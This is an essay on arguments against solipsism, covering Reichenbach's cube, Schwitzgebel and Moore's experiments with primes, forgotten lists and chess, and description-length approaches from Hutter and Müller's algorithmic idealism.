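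Huemer uses likelihoods to explain why simplicity often matters. If my lamp and computer go off at the same moment, a power failure is a better explanation than two separate faults. But suppose I leave both on, go away for six months, and find them off when I return. One power failure is still the simpler explanation, but it would have to have begun shortly before I came home, because power failures rarely last long. Two separate faults at some time in those six months are now more probable. Simplicity seems to have mattered in the first case only because the simpler hypothesis made it more probable that both would go off at once.

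On this account, solipsism's small number of entities and realism's tidier laws count in favour of each view only so far as they make our actual experiences more probable. Bare solipsism does not make the agreement between sight and touch probable, but a solipsist who adopts a law linking the two can expect that agreement as confidently as a realist can. The likelihoods then differ only if the realist has reason to expect some experience that the solipsist's law does not predict.

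## Tests that start from one's own experience

No evidence seems able to count against a solipsist whose law of experience predicts everything a realist predicts. Hans Reichenbach argued in 1938 that two theories can predict exactly the same observations and still differ in probability. In 2015 Eric Schwitzgebel and Alan Moore instead looked for experiences that a solipsist should not expect, and published three experiments that one could carry out without assuming that anyone else exists.

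Neither attempt is a proof. The logician Charles McCarty argues that there can't be one, because whatever follows logically from premises that are true for a solipsist is also true for the solipsist. A successful refutation would have to rely on some weaker kind of inference.

### Shadows in a cube

Reichenbach (1938), in *Impressions and the External World*, imagines that all of humanity lives inside a huge cube with walls of translucent white cloth. A repulsive force stops people from going near the walls. Birds fly about outside, and the sun casts their shadows on the ceiling. A friendly ghost has arranged mirrors so that each bird also casts a shadow on a side wall. The people inside can see the shadows, but they cannot see the birds or hear them sing.

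Reichenbach thinks people would at first take the cube to be the whole world and the shadows to be dark spots that run about on its walls. Then a Copernicus looks at the spots through a telescope and notices that they come in pairs. If a spot on the ceiling has a short neck, a spot on the side wall usually has one too. The two spots follow different paths, but they wag their tails at the same moment, and when one loses its tail in a fight, so does the other. Copernicus concludes that a single animal outside the cube causes both spots.

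This is an inference to a common cause, a single cause that accounts for a correlation between two kinds of event. Suppose that each spot wags its tail a fifth of the time. If the two spots have nothing to do with each other, the probability that they match on ten separate wags is 1 in 5^10, or about 1 in 10 million. If both are shadows of one bird, they are certain to match.

Neuber (2021) recounts that Reichenbach wanted to distinguish the "logical empiricism" of Berlin from the logical positivism of Vienna. Reichenbach's Copernicus argues with a positivist who claims that talk of birds is only another way of talking about pairs of spots. Reichenbach replies that the bird theory must mean something more, because it makes the matches probable, whereas they would be an extraordinary coincidence if there were only spots. The positivist then adds a law that whatever happens to one spot in a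 pair also happens to the other. Now both theories predict that the matches will continue, and no observation inside the cube can favour either. A solipsist who links sight to touch by a law of experience is in the same position.

Reichenbach's physicist grants that such a coupling is possible but thinks it very improbable. Whenever the physicist has seen dark spots change together like this, they were shadows of a third body, so there is probably one here too.

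Elliott Sober pointed out in 2011 that the argument changes at this stage. The physicist can argue against chance by comparing likelihoods, but the bird theory and the coupling law have equal likelihoods, so the physicist must say that the bird theory has a higher prior probability. In the cube, past experience of shadows gives a reason to say so.

Schwitzgebel objected in 2013 that past experience is not so uniform. A mirror can reflect light from one screen onto another, and a thin screen can pass its image on to a second screen directly behind it. In both cases one spot causes the other. His more serious objection is that the argument does not carry over to experience. People in the cube have seen objects and their shadows side by side, so they know what usually lies behind matching spots. I have never seen what lies behind matching sights and sounds, because whatever I see is another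 experience.

The physicist therefore needs a reason for the higher prior that does not come from past observation. Bradley offers such a reason by applying his two arguments for simple theories to the cube, where they favour one thing outside it over two.

For Bradley, the matches matter because they make a single cause possible. If one shadow moved in a circle and the other in a straight line, one bird could hardly cast both. The argument does not rely on the matches being improbable in themselves, since any exact pair of paths is as unlikely as any other, just as the lottery draw 1 to 6 is as unlikely as any other.

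He also denies that correlated events must have a common cause. Bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice have both risen for centuries, presumably without a common cause. His argument explains why Copernicus should believe in one bird rather than two for each pair of shadows. However, the positivist with the coupling law believes in no birds, and counting the things outside the cube gives no reason to prefer one bird per pair to none.

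### Waves on a beach

Sober tried to strengthen Reichenbach's argument with the idea that if one thing causes another, intervening on the first should change the second. Nobody in the cube can interfere with the spots, but I can interfere with my own experiences. Boge, in *Back to Kant! QBism, Phenomenology, and Reality from Invariants*, describes Sober's example, in which I sit on a beach and see and hear the waves crash. If the sight caused the sound, shutting my eyes should silence the waves, but I still hear them. If the sound caused the sight, plugging my ears should make the waves disappear, but I still see them.

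Reichenbach held that if two kinds of event are reliably correlated, and neither follows logically from the other, then one causes the other or they have a common cause. The common cause must also screen them off from each other. This means that, once we take the cause C into account, the sight W and the sound S are independent:

P(W and S | C) = P(W | C) × P(S | C)

The sea meets this condition. Suppose I am beside it and shut my eyes half the time and, independently, block my ears half the time. I then see waves half the time, hear them half the time, and do both a quarter of the time, as the formula requires.

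A solipsist has to find an experience that is the common cause of seeing and hearing waves, and the obvious candidate is my intention to go to the beach. Suppose half my planned trips fail. Given the intention, the probability of seeing waves is 1/2, and so is the probability of hearing them. If the intention screened off seeing waves from hearing them, I would do both a quarter of the time. In fact I do both about half the time, because on nearly every planned trip I do both or neither.

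Sober adds a case in which I form the intention and immediately become unconscious. When I wake, I either see and hear waves or do neither, and I had no experiences in between that could explain why the sight and sound go together. He concludes that something besides my intention is involved.

The solipsist could still say that the sight causes the sound, and that shutting my eyes is a clumsy intervention. It removes the sight, which should stop the sound, but it also produces the sound by another route, so I notice no change. Boge calls this "obviously conspiratorial". It assumes a causal link that never shows up in any statistics, because a second link always cancels it exactly.

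Schwitzgebel found a better answer for the solipsist in 2013. My first beach-like experience could be the common cause. It causes the next one, which causes the one after that, and so on. While my eyes are shut, the sound of waves at one moment causes the sound at the next, and would also cause the sight of waves if I seemed to open my eyes. If I shut my eyes and stop my ears at the same time, my belief that I am about to see and hear waves can continue the chain.

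This works as long as some suitable experience is always present. But it does not cover Sober's case of regaining consciousness on the beach, where the sight and the sound begin together, with no earlier beach-like experience to cause them. The solipsist would have to posit a law that they begin together, which is the coupling law again.

### Two boxes with coloured lights

Boge's 2021 reply to Sober, repeated in *Back to Kant!*, uses a device that the physicist David Mermin described in 1981 to show how strange quantum mechanics is. Two boxes stand on opposite sides of a source, each with a red light, a green light and a switch with two settings. The boxes repeatedly flash at the same moment, and just before each flash the switches may change, with no discernible connection between them.

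A scientist records thousands of flashes. Each box flashes red half the time and green half the time. When both switches are at setting 2, the boxes flash different colours in only about 15 per cent of cases. With any other combination of settings, they do so in about 85 per cent.

The scientist naturally suspects a common cause. Perhaps the source sends out pairs of particles that fix in advance which colour each box, A and B, will flash at each setting. To produce the pattern perfectly, A's colour at setting 1 must differ from B's at both settings, so B must have the same colour at both. A's colour at setting 2 must differ from B's at setting 1, so it must also differ from B's at setting 2. But the pattern requires A and B to match when both are at setting 2.

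Any pair of particles can therefore meet at most three of the four requirements. If the settings vary at random and independently of the source, the boxes can follow the pattern at most 75 per cent of the time. They actually follow it about 85 per cent of the time, so there is no common cause of this kind.

The scientist cannot explain the pattern by saying that one box influences the other, since nothing anyone does to one box changes the statistics of the other. One can suppose that the source influences the switches, or that causes work backwards in time. All these explanations need links that leave no trace in the statistics, which was Boge's complaint about the solipsist's account of the waves. Realists and solipsists explain the lights equally badly. Boge imagines the solipsist replying that perhaps the external world isn't "doing the work after all".

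Boge's example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that every reliable correlation has an ordinary common cause. But a sea would be a satisfactory common cause of the sight and sound of the waves, and the failure to find a common cause for the lights is no reason to reject the sea. The example does give the solipsist a precedent. Physicists work successfully with a law that describes the lights without agreeing on any cause behind it, so a law that links sight to sound without an underlying cause is not absurd.

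### Why surprises are not enough

Boge thinks another good reason to believe in an external world is that experience so often resists us. The physicist Christopher Fuchs finds evidence of an independent world in the "unpredictable kicks" we constantly get from it. Fuchs is a founder of QBism, an interpretation on which quantum theory guides each person's expectations about their own experiences. Another physicist, Bernard d'Espagnat, pointed out that experiments refute even our most beautiful theories. He wrote that "something says no" and that this something cannot be us.

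Schwitzgebel and Moore disagree, because a solipsist need not claim to control experience. They admit that some remarks by Locke, Berkeley and Fichte suggest a solipsist who does claim this, but they call that view a "flimsy cousin" of the one worth refuting. Many physicists accept that some material events are random without inferring an immaterial cause. In the same way, a solipsist can accept that some experiences are random without inferring that something unexperienced causes them.

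D'Espagnat's refuted theories are a harder case for the solipsist, because a failed prediction is more than a random event. But the solipsist can accept that my experience has patterns I have not found yet. Schwitzgebel and Moore suggest that the afterimage of a bright light might always have exactly the complementary colour, even if I have never noticed this. If I theorised that afterimages were always blue, my own experience would refute the theory, and explaining why would not require an external world. A surprise alone is therefore not evidence against solipsism. Schwitzgebel and Moore look for surprises that show more knowledge or skill than I have.

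### Prime numbers

Schwitzgebel carried out the experiments on himself in one uninterrupted day. He used only what a solipsist may consistently rely on, so he trusted his memory of that day but did not assume that anything had existed the day before. He drafted the write-up beforehand with dummy results from pilot runs, so that on the day he could think through the argument with the real figures. He did the statistics by hand, since a solipsist cannot begin by trusting a calculator.

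For the first experiment he seemed to remember programming a spreadsheet to pick numbers between 1000 and 4000, leaving out multiples of 2, 3 and 5, and to mark any number as prime or nonprime. He guessed which of 20 such numbers were prime, spending about two seconds on each. Then he pasted them into the apparent spreadsheet, which marked them all at once. Finally he worked out the right answers by long division.

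He reasoned that if only his stream of experience exists, nothing in the universe can recognise primes faster than he can, so the apparent spreadsheet should be no more accurate than his guesses. He guessed right for 11 numbers out of 20, and his long division agreed with the spreadsheet on 19. When he repeated the test with 20 numbers in Roman numerals, he got 13 right and the spreadsheet again got 19. He later found a mistake in his own working on the one disputed number in each round, so the spreadsheet had been right all 40 times.

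If each of its first 20 answers had only a 55 per cent chance of being right, like his guesses, the spreadsheet would get 19 or more right about once in 9,000 attempts. Luck is therefore a very unlikely explanation, and the remaining question is whether a solipsist could have expected the result.

Schwitzgebel and Moore consider the reply that a law of experience connects the look of a numeral directly with the word that appears beside it. They object that prime numerals don't share a distinctive look. The numerals 1867 and 3023 are prime and 1387 is not, but 1867 looks no more like 3023 than like 1387, and none of them looks like MMCCCXXXIII, which is also prime. The primes share a fact about the numbers they stand for, and Schwitzgebel was not conscious of that fact when the word appeared. The solipsist therefore needs a basic law that depends on meanings nobody has recognised, in any familiar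 system of numerals. Schwitzgebel and Moore find this too complicated and arbitrary for a basic law of the universe.

One could make the law a little less strange. Schwitzgebel understood each numeral as he read it, so the number itself was in some sense present in his experience, and whether it is prime depends on the number alone. A law about the number would cover both kinds of numeral. But a law about primes would still be odd among laws that otherwise concern how colours, shapes and sounds follow one another. A realist needs no such law, because a machine can find primes by repeated division, and the general laws of physics cover every step.

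Schwitzgebel and Moore discovered afterwards that a character in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* (1961) performs a similar experiment.

### Forgotten lists

The second experiment tested whether anything could stay the same after Schwitzgebel had forgotten it. He heard an apparent person, whom he took to be Alan Moore, read out a list of 20 three-digit numbers twice. He recalled as many as he could, then tried to pick them out from a list of 40. They repeated the test with 20 groups of three letters, adding a two-minute delay to make it harder. After each test, the apparent Alan showed him a written list and said it was the original.

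On Schwitzgebel's reading of solipsism, only his own memory could connect the written list with the one he had heard, so the items he had forgotten should match only by luck. He recalled 7 of the numbers and 8 of the letter groups, without any false recalls, and recognised 14 numbers and 18 letter groups.

Schwitzgebel could not check items he had forgotten from memory, so he had Alan generate each list by a simple rule and reveal the rule at the end. The numbers came from the decimal expansion of 1/2012, which begins 497017892 after the initial zeros. The letters came from Martin Luther King's most famous speech with every other letter missing, so that "I have a dream" gives IAE and DEM. Schwitzgebel worked through both rules by hand and found that they produced the complete written lists.

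The items he remembered from the original lists also fitted the rules. Unless this was luck, the same rules had produced the original lists, including the items he had forgotten. Schwitzgebel and Moore calculate that, even if there were a billion equally simple rules, the chance that one of them would fit seven remembered items by accident is about one in a million. Their calculation seems to count only items in the right position on the list. If position is ignored, the chance for the seven numbers is closer to 1 in 2,500, which is still small.

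A solipsist might say that Schwitzgebel made up the rules when Alan seemed to announce them, and that this caused him to have heard matching lists earlier, but then the cause would come after its effect. Alternatively, hearing the list might have caused him to see the same list several minutes later. Schwitzgebel and Moore think this is the solipsist's best defence, but they see two problems with it. The cause would act across a gap in time with nothing in between to carry the information, and the causal law would have to depend on meanings he was not aware of, such as the meaning carried by every other letter of a speech.

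The gap counts against radical solipsism less than they suggest. A radical solipsist has nowhere to store a forgotten item, and so already needs causes that act across gaps to explain how it comes back to mind. Forgotten items can also affect experience without being recalled, since Schwitzgebel recognised 14 numbers but recalled only 7. If solipsism allows laws for such effects, it may also allow one that makes the written list match the spoken one.

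The numbers are also better evidence than the letters. The gap between 14 and 20 for the numbers is significant, but the 18 letter groups he recognised are not significantly fewer than the 20 on the written list.

The solipsist still has trouble explaining why the list differed from everything else Schwitzgebel had heard that day. He kept only part of the rest in mind, as one would expect if only experience existed, yet the written list was complete. A realist can explain this by a sheet of notes in Alan's hand, which stays the same when Schwitzgebel's attention fades.

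### Chess

In the third experiment, Schwitzgebel, who thinks he is bad at chess, played 20 games against the apparent Alan, who had said he was good at it. They allowed about five seconds for each move. Schwitzgebel reasoned that if solipsism is true, nothing plays chess better than he does, so he should not lose more often than chance would allow. He lost 17 games, won two and drew one by stalemate. If each of the 19 decided games had been a coin toss, his chance of losing 17 or more would have been about 1 in 2,700.

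Predicting an even score is generous to the solipsist. An even score would make sense if Schwitzgebel were choosing the moves for both sides. If nobody was choosing the other side's moves, they should have been poor or even illegal, and he should have won nearly every game.

He had a motive to lose, since he wanted to show that there is a world. He replies that he would have noticed a conscious wish to lose, but noticed only a determination to win as many games as he could. An unconscious wish to lose would itself refute radical solipsism.

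A solipsist can compare the games to a dream of losing at chess. Schwitzgebel and Moore answer that a dream is usually vague about the moves or gets them wrong. Someone can dream of proving Fermat's last theorem, but the dream does not contain a proof. Schwitzgebel saw particular moves, found them surprising, and then understood why they were good. To dream up moves like these, some part of him would have to play better chess than he consciously can.

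The solipsist can reply that apparent moves follow one another according to laws, and that I recognise how strong they are only in retrospect. As in the experiment with primes, this reply makes solipsism more complicated, but to a greater degree, because the law would have to select moves that lead to my defeat. Whether a number is prime depends on that number alone, whereas the strength of a move depends on the whole position and on what could happen many moves later.

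The solipsist can also decline to explain the defeats. Schwitzgebel and Moore consider this unscientific because the existence of a hostile intelligence would readily explain them.

### What could have won the games

Schwitzgebel and Moore conclude that something exists outside Schwitzgebel's stream of experience. But their experiments compare the performance of the apparent spreadsheet and the apparent Alan only with what Schwitzgebel can do consciously, so that performance could still come from the wide solipsist's unconscious mind or from a demon that plays chess.

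The results also do not show that Alan has experiences. Schwitzgebel and Moore point out that a chess program would have won as easily, and they describe believing that Alan is a real person with a mind of his own as going out on a limb. They note that their best experiments all set Schwitzgebel against another intelligence or a device made by one, and they are unsure whether this was an accident. The lists come closest to an exception, because a sheet of paper can keep a list unchanged without any intelligence.

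In a joking footnote, Alan Moore agrees that he exists but says it is not clear that he should accept that Schwitzgebel does. In the world of the experiment, Moore is "some sort of chess-playing god", and a god cannot escape solipsism by these methods. The tests give evidence of an external world only to someone who fails them, so a person who recognised primes at a glance, never forgot a list and never lost a game would need to find a different test.

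### A solipsism that takes no risks

The experiments count against a solipsist only if solipsism leads one to expect different results than realism does. Schwitzgebel and Moore admit that it is hard to know what experience should be like if solipsism is true, and that a solipsist can avoid every conflict with realism in advance, either by predicting nothing or by adopting the as-if law. They regard both options as defective by scientific standards. A solipsism that predicts nothing has the same weakness as Huemer's broad vat hypothesis, and the as-if law is built to agree with realism and makes no new predictions.

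Reichenbach argued that no observation refutes a statement about physical things with certainty, so we should not require a theory here to be conclusively refutable. If a book falls straight through what looks like a table, the table may be an optical illusion, or the book may not be solid. These experiments still put realism at little risk. If Schwitzgebel had won all 20 games, he would have concluded that Alan was a poor player, not that there was no external world.

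Bayes' theorem gives a measure of how strongly the experiments count against solipsism. Suppose a solipsist is initially 90 per cent confident that experience contains no skill greater than one's own, and 10 per cent confident in the as-if law. The results are nearly impossible on the first view, but as probable on the as-if law as on realism. Averaged over the two views by the solipsist's confidence in each, they are about a tenth as probable on solipsism as on realism. The odds on solipsism against realism therefore fall by a factor of about ten.

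Repeating the experiments a thousand times would hardly lower the odds of solipsism any further, because by then the solipsist would be almost certain of the as-if law. If the solipsist had started by giving that law only one chance in a million, the odds would have fallen by a factor of about a million. How strongly the experiments count against solipsism therefore depends on how probable the as-if law was to begin with. Schwitzgebel returns to the experiments in *The Weirdness of the World* and still thinks it reasonable not to dismiss entirely the possibility that only one's own mind exists.

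Reichenbach had already described a man who believes that things stop existing whenever he looks away. The man puts a kettle of cold water on the fire, leaves, and finds it boiling five minutes later. He says his looking produced the kettle in the state it would have reached if it had been there all along. If he turns away from a tree and still sees its shadow, he says the shadow is an after-effect of a tree that no longer exists. He needs one set of optical laws for things he is looking at and another for things he is not, but no experience will contradict him.

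Reichenbach tried to use probability against a man who doubts that things persist when he looks away. The man sees that things persist when other people look away, so they probably persist when he does too. But he can reply that he is the exception, since all his evidence comes from cases where other people looked away. Reichenbach concedes that this reply blocks the inference.

He does not seem to notice that it also threatens the argument he had just made about death, that the world will probably outlast me because many people like me have died without the world ending. I could reply that I am the exception here too. A radical solipsist does not need this reply, because they never granted that the people who looked away or died were more than parts of an experience.

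Reichenbach decides the matter by the rule that we should describe the world so that, as far as possible, the same causal laws hold whether or not anyone is looking. The rule doesn't always lead us to believe in unseen things. We usually can't find laws connecting what we see in one dream with what we see in the next, so we don't suppose that the things we dream of exist in between. In waking life we can find such laws, and they require the kettle to be on the fire while the man is out of the room.

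Reichenbach regards the choice of this rule as a decision and does not call the man's way of speaking false. The man means by "the kettle exists" roughly what other people mean by "I see the kettle", so he cannot say that an unseen kettle exists. Someone who wants to be able to say this has a reason to reject his language, but that reason concerns what we want to say and does not show that the kettle is there.

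## Measuring simplicity by the length of a program

Reichenbach objected that the man with the vanishing kettle needs a second set of optical laws, but he had no way to say how much an extra law should count against a theory, or how many extra things one should accept to avoid it. Description length assigns a number to both the laws and the things. It also comes with a rule for turning lengths into probabilities, which specifies how fast probability should fall as complexity rises, a question Bradley's argument left open.

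### From short programs to probabilities

Computers store data as bits, each a 0 or a 1. A very short program can print a string of a million 0s. The first million binary digits of π look disordered, yet a few lines of code can calculate them. If someone tosses a coin a million times and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it, because the tosses have no pattern that a program could use.

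A string's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity (K), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. K is about a million for the coin tosses, but little more than 20 for the million 0s, because writing "one million" in binary takes 20 bits. Nobody can calculate K in general. Someone who finds a 200-bit program that prints a string knows that its K is at most 200, but usually cannot prove that no shorter program exists.

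Suppose someone writes programs at random, tossing a coin for each bit. The probability of getting a particular 10-bit program is 1 in 1,024, and for a particular 20-bit program it is about 1 in a million. The algorithmic probability of a string is the probability that a computer running a random program will print it. This is roughly 2^(−K), so each extra bit in the shortest description roughly halves it.

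In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed using this probability to predict how data will continue. After a run of 1,000 ones, for example, his method typically gives a 0 a probability of about 1 in 1,000. If the data come from any process that a computer could simulate, his predictions almost certainly approach the true probabilities in the long run.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, offers a proof of Ockham's principle along these lines. Suppose that all programs of up to 1,000 bits are equally probable, and that a computer ignores whatever comes after the end of a program. One can then add any 800 bits to a 200-bit program without changing what it does, which gives about 2^800 programs with the same output. A 210-bit program has only about 2^790 such variants, so its output is 1,024 times less probable. Simple outputs are therefore more probable, even though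 nearly all the programs are long.

Hutter assumes that every universe a computer could generate exists and that we are in a randomly chosen one. A solipsist will not accept that all those universes exist, but can do the same calculation by supposing that a random program generated their stream of experience.

The length of a program also depends on the computer that runs it. A universal computer can simulate any other, given a translator. If the translator that lets one computer simulate another takes 300 bits, a string's shortest program on the first is at most 300 bits longer than on the second. This limit is the same for every string, so the choice of computer matters less as the data grow.

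For a fixed amount of data, though, the choice of computer can matter enormously. Someone could design a computer that prints my whole stream of experience if the program begins with a 1, and otherwise works normally. On that computer, the stream has a description length of one bit. This looks like cheating, because the machine already contains the answer. But to exclude the machine as too complicated, we would need a measure of complexity for machines, and the same question would arise about that measure.

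The physicist Markus Müller avoids the problem by drawing only conclusions that hold for every universal computer, provided that we use the same computer throughout. This is reasonable, but it means that a difference of 20 bits between two theories may not be evidence for either. Differences that keep growing as the data accumulate are much better evidence, because they will eventually exceed the length of any translator.

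### Three programs for one stream

To apply this to solipsism, one has to treat a life's experience as a string of bits. Hutter treats an observer's experience as a single binary sequence that gets longer with time. For a robot, the sequence could be its camera recording, and for a person, the signals in the optic and other sensory nerves.

Nerves are parts of a body, so a solipsist cannot start from them and would have to encode the experiences themselves. Nobody knows how to do that for the smell of coffee. However, the choice of code does not matter. In *Law without law* (Müller 2019), the predictions stay the same if one swaps the 0s and 1s, or recodes the string by any other computable rule that preserves the order in which the bits arrived. The string then records only the pattern of experience, not what having it is like, but solipsists and realists are both trying to explain that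 pattern.

Suppose my stream so far is 1,000 bits long, and consider three programs that print it. A literal list contains the 1,000 bits and an instruction to print them. A world program has 150 bits of code that calculate how a world develops and a 50-bit locator that picks out one observer in it, and it prints what that observer experiences. A laws-only program calculates each experience from earlier ones and calculates nothing else.

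| Program | Length in bits | Probability compared with the world program |
|---|---|---|
| World program with locator | 200 | – |
| Literal list | 1,000 | about 10^240 times lower |
| Laws-only program, if a short one exists | 180 | about a million times higher |
| Laws-only program, if the shortest is long | 600 | about 10^120 times lower |

The literal list is far too long, so the result depends on how short a laws-only program can be. For some streams of experience, it would clearly be the shortest. If my whole experience were an endlessly rising musical scale, adding a world and a locator would only make the program longer, and solipsism would be the simpler theory.

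My actual experience seems different, because it includes incidents like the cat's torn packet, where the realist adds one unobserved event and the solipsist needs a new law. Suppose both programs start at 200 bits, and each such incident adds 10 bits to the world program and 25 to the laws-only program. After 20 incidents the programs are 400 and 700 bits long, and a well-chosen computer might still cancel the difference. After 200 they are 2,200 and 5,200 bits long. A difference that grows like this would count against the laws-only program on every computer.

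Nobody has written either program for a real life, so these figures are only illustrations. The case for the world program rests on the success of physics and on the fact, which Mill conceded, that few regular sequences have been found among actual sensations. Since K is not computable, a solipsist can always hope that someone will find a short laws-only program, but that hope gives no reason to prefer solipsism now.

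A solipsist also has a better option, the as-if law. Here that means using the world program but treating everything in it except the printed output as intermediate calculation. In terms of programs, Deutsch's complaint is that the solipsist's shortest program is the same as the realist's. Neither denying nor claiming that the world exists adds any bits, because neither changes what the program prints. Description length is therefore a strong argument against a solipsist who refuses to calculate a world, but not against one who calculates it and then denies that it exists.

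### The cost of saying where one is

Without the locator, we could select a short program merely because its output includes everything. Hutter's example is a program that writes out the binary numbers in order (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on). The program is very short, and its output contains every finite string, including a complete record of my life. But it predicts nothing unless I know where in the sequence my life is, and specifying that position takes about as many bits as writing out the life. Hutter therefore selects the theory for which the world program and the locator have the smallest total length.

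This rule can measure how much a large universe adds to the length of a program. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have existed. If they are numbered by date of creation, picking out the Sun takes about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and one person among seven billion another 33, for a total of 111 bits. He guesses that a program for all of known physics would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 characters, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that, still about 16,000 bits.

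By this measure, the realist's billions of people and far more numerous objects add little to the length of the program. Doubling the number of stars adds one bit. Saying which person is me takes 33 bits, less than 1 per cent of the bits needed to state the laws. A law of nature that made an exception for a single person would also need at least 33 extra bits, since it would have to identify that person.

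Hutter also has a way to deal with chance, which bears on Schwitzgebel's objection that the realist's world has too many unexplained coincidences. If a theory gives only probabilities, one adds the number of bits it takes to record what actually happened:

total length = length of world program + length of observer program + |log₂ P(o)|

Here P(o) is the probability that the theory gives to the observations. For the solipsist who had to guess in which of ten columns the moving bar would reappear, each dark spell takes 3.3 bits to encode, and 20 of them take 66. A law about dark spells is worth adding if one can state it in fewer than 66 bits.

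P(o) is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways the universe might be that would lead to the observations o. This sum includes all the arrangements of sand that never affect what I experience, so the realist does not have to specify which one is actual. If Hutter's measure is right, most of the coincidences that troubled Schwitzgebel do not count against realism.

The 111 bits cover only the observer's position, but the observer program also has to specify what the observer can perceive. Hutter mostly considers a video camera, for which this is fairly simple. For a person, the program would have to find a nervous system among the particles and apply psychophysical laws to it. Bridging Gifford's gap between having a shape and looking that shape would therefore take an unknown number of extra bits, which a laws-only program would not need.

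Hutter suggests that if the shortest pair of programs includes a substantial world program, one might treat this as evidence for an objective reality. A solipsist can reply that the boundary between the two programs is arbitrary. Moving the world program into the observer program adds only a few bits, and the observer program then calculates a world before picking out an observer in it. Hutter uses the same method to show that a program for all computable universes does almost as well as any specific theory of our universe, once its observer program contains that theory. He also assumes that an objective world exists, so he was not trying to refute solipsism.

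### Müller's two postulates

Müller drops the assumption of an objective world but keeps the probabilities. He wants to answer the question "What will I see next?" In physics, we usually answer it by working out what will happen to my body. But suppose that a machine scans my brain tonight and a computer then simulates several slightly different copies. Someone who knew every physical fact about the bodies and computers involved still would not know which experience I should expect, or whether I should expect to wake up in a simulation at all.

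Müller's *Algorithmic idealism* (2025) presents his theory as two postulates. The first is that everything there is to say about a first person at a given moment, including their past and future, depends on their self state. This is an abstract pattern that covers all of the person's present experiences and memories, including unconscious ones. It would not cover the craters on the far side of the Moon unless the person had seen a photograph of them.

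Müller holds that a person is a pattern, which may occur in several brains or in none. Many philosophers think of a mind as a pattern, but they suppose that it belongs to a particular brain in a particular place. Müller's view also differs from older forms of idealism, on which reality consists of minds, because a self state does not have to be conscious.

The second postulate is that I will move from my present self state to another, and that the chance of each possible next state is what an ideal method of induction would predict from my present one. These chances are not anyone's beliefs. An insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall, even though it cannot calculate that chance, because its nervous system contains enough information to predict the fall.

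Müller has worked out a preliminary version called the bit model. Self states are finite strings of 0s and 1s, each step adds one bit at the end, and algorithmic probability gives the chance that the new bit is 0 or 1. Different computers give somewhat different chances, and Müller concludes that nature does not fix their exact values. The model also implies that nobody forgets anything, because each string contains all the earlier ones. Müller regards this as a defect and is working on a better version.

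Müller's main theorem applies to any probabilistic world that a computer could simulate, together with a locator for an observer in it. If K is the length of the shortest program for the resulting chances, then with probability at least 2^(−K) the chances in the bit model get closer and closer to those in that world as the string grows. Someone to whom this happens can predict their experiences by treating themselves as an inhabitant of that world, although on Müller's view only the string and the chances of its next bit exist.

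The proof works because algorithmic probability combines the predictions of all programs and gives simpler ones more weight. As the bits accumulate, programs that predicted them badly lose influence. If the string happens to develop as it would in a certain simple world, the program for that world comes to dominate the predictions of later bits. A world with a K of 10 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,024 of emerging in this way, and one with a K of 200 has a probability of at least roughly 1 in 10^60.

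Müller argues that this explains why we seem to live in a world with simple laws, and why that world seems to have had a beginning. A short program starts from a simple state, and its calculation becomes more complicated as it runs. Someone who works backwards from their present surroundings should therefore arrive at something simple and compact, like the Big Bang.

The theorem supports this conclusion less strongly than it may seem to. A "world" that only tosses a fair coin and one that prints only 0s have some of the shortest programs, so the theorem also guarantees a substantial chance of endless static or endless 0s. Our own physics takes thousands of bits to specify, so the probability the theorem guarantees it is negligible. Müller also does not know whether experience is certain to settle into some computable pattern. The theory does much better at explaining why order should continue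 once a self state contains long and orderly memories.

### A friend's sunrise

If my world is only a pattern in my experience, the people I meet in it might not correspond to anyone's real point of view. Müller considers Alice, who has come to live as if in a simple world, where she meets Bob. Alice's world assigns a probability to her seeing Bob watch the sun rise tomorrow. Bob's brain also contains a string of bits, and if that string is a self state, the second postulate assigns a probability to its owner experiencing a sunrise. For a realist the two probabilities are obviously equal, because they concern the same event, but Müller has to prove that they are.

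He proves that they almost certainly converge as Bob's string gets longer, again because predictions based on algorithmic probability improve with more data. Bob's memories contain evidence about the laws of Alice's world, and once there is enough to identify that world, his own chances follow its laws. So if Alice will almost certainly see Bob see the sunrise, Bob will almost certainly see it.

The proof needs Bob's string to be long enough, and it assumes that Bob survives in Alice's world and never forgets anything. As a rule of thumb, his self state must be much more complex than the program for Alice's world plus a locator for Bob. If that program takes 200 bits and Bob's state has a complexity of 20 bits, his memories fit many simpler worlds, and what happens to him may differ completely from what Alice sees happen to the Bob she knows. Müller originally called such a Bob a probabilistic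 zombie.

Probabilistic zombies may be conscious, so the name was misleading, and Müller now calls them changelings, after the beings that demons were supposed to leave in place of stolen children. Suppose I run a computer simulation whose inhabitants include Charlie, and I suddenly put a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house. Charlie's self state just beforehand gives no hint of a rabbit, so she herself will almost certainly go on to have an ordinary day. The astonished Charlie on my screen is also someone, but she is an extremely improbable continuation of the Charlie I knew.

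The agreement also fails when someone dies. If a meteorite kills Bob, Alice's world contains no further states of him, but under the second postulate he always has a next state. Müller concludes that Bob's first-person perspective continues somehow, although he cannot yet say what Bob would experience and suspects that Bob would lose most of his memories.

### What the probabilities are probabilities of

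In their 2026 paper, McQueen and Müller tried an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on their disagreement. Psychologists who do this usually design an experiment both sides accept, but no experiment could settle this dispute. Instead, McQueen, the realist, wrote objections to Müller's theory and Müller replied.

McQueen first objects that it is unclear what the chances in the second postulate are chances of. If "you" will be in another self state next, something must go from one state to the other. McQueen considers two accounts of what this something is, which correspond to the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between the Ego Theory and the Bundle Theory of the self.

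On the Ego Theory, selves exist in addition to self states and jump from one to the next. There is then a definite number of selves, and some self states may be empty. If a relative's self made an improbable jump into some other state while we were talking, I would go on talking to someone with no self. Or suppose that surgeons divide a brain and put the halves into two bodies. On the theory, each half has a chance of about 1/2 of being what the patient becomes, so one half would get the self and the other would have none, and nobody could tell which half had it.

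On the Bundle Theory, a self is only a series of suitably connected states. Parfit could explain the connection by the persistence of bodies and brains through space and time. That explanation is unavailable if the states are strings of bits, which have no location. A reader's present state could be followed by one of reading the next sentence, rereading this one or throwing the page away, and all of these states exist. If only the most probable successor counted as the same self, nothing improbable could ever happen to anyone.

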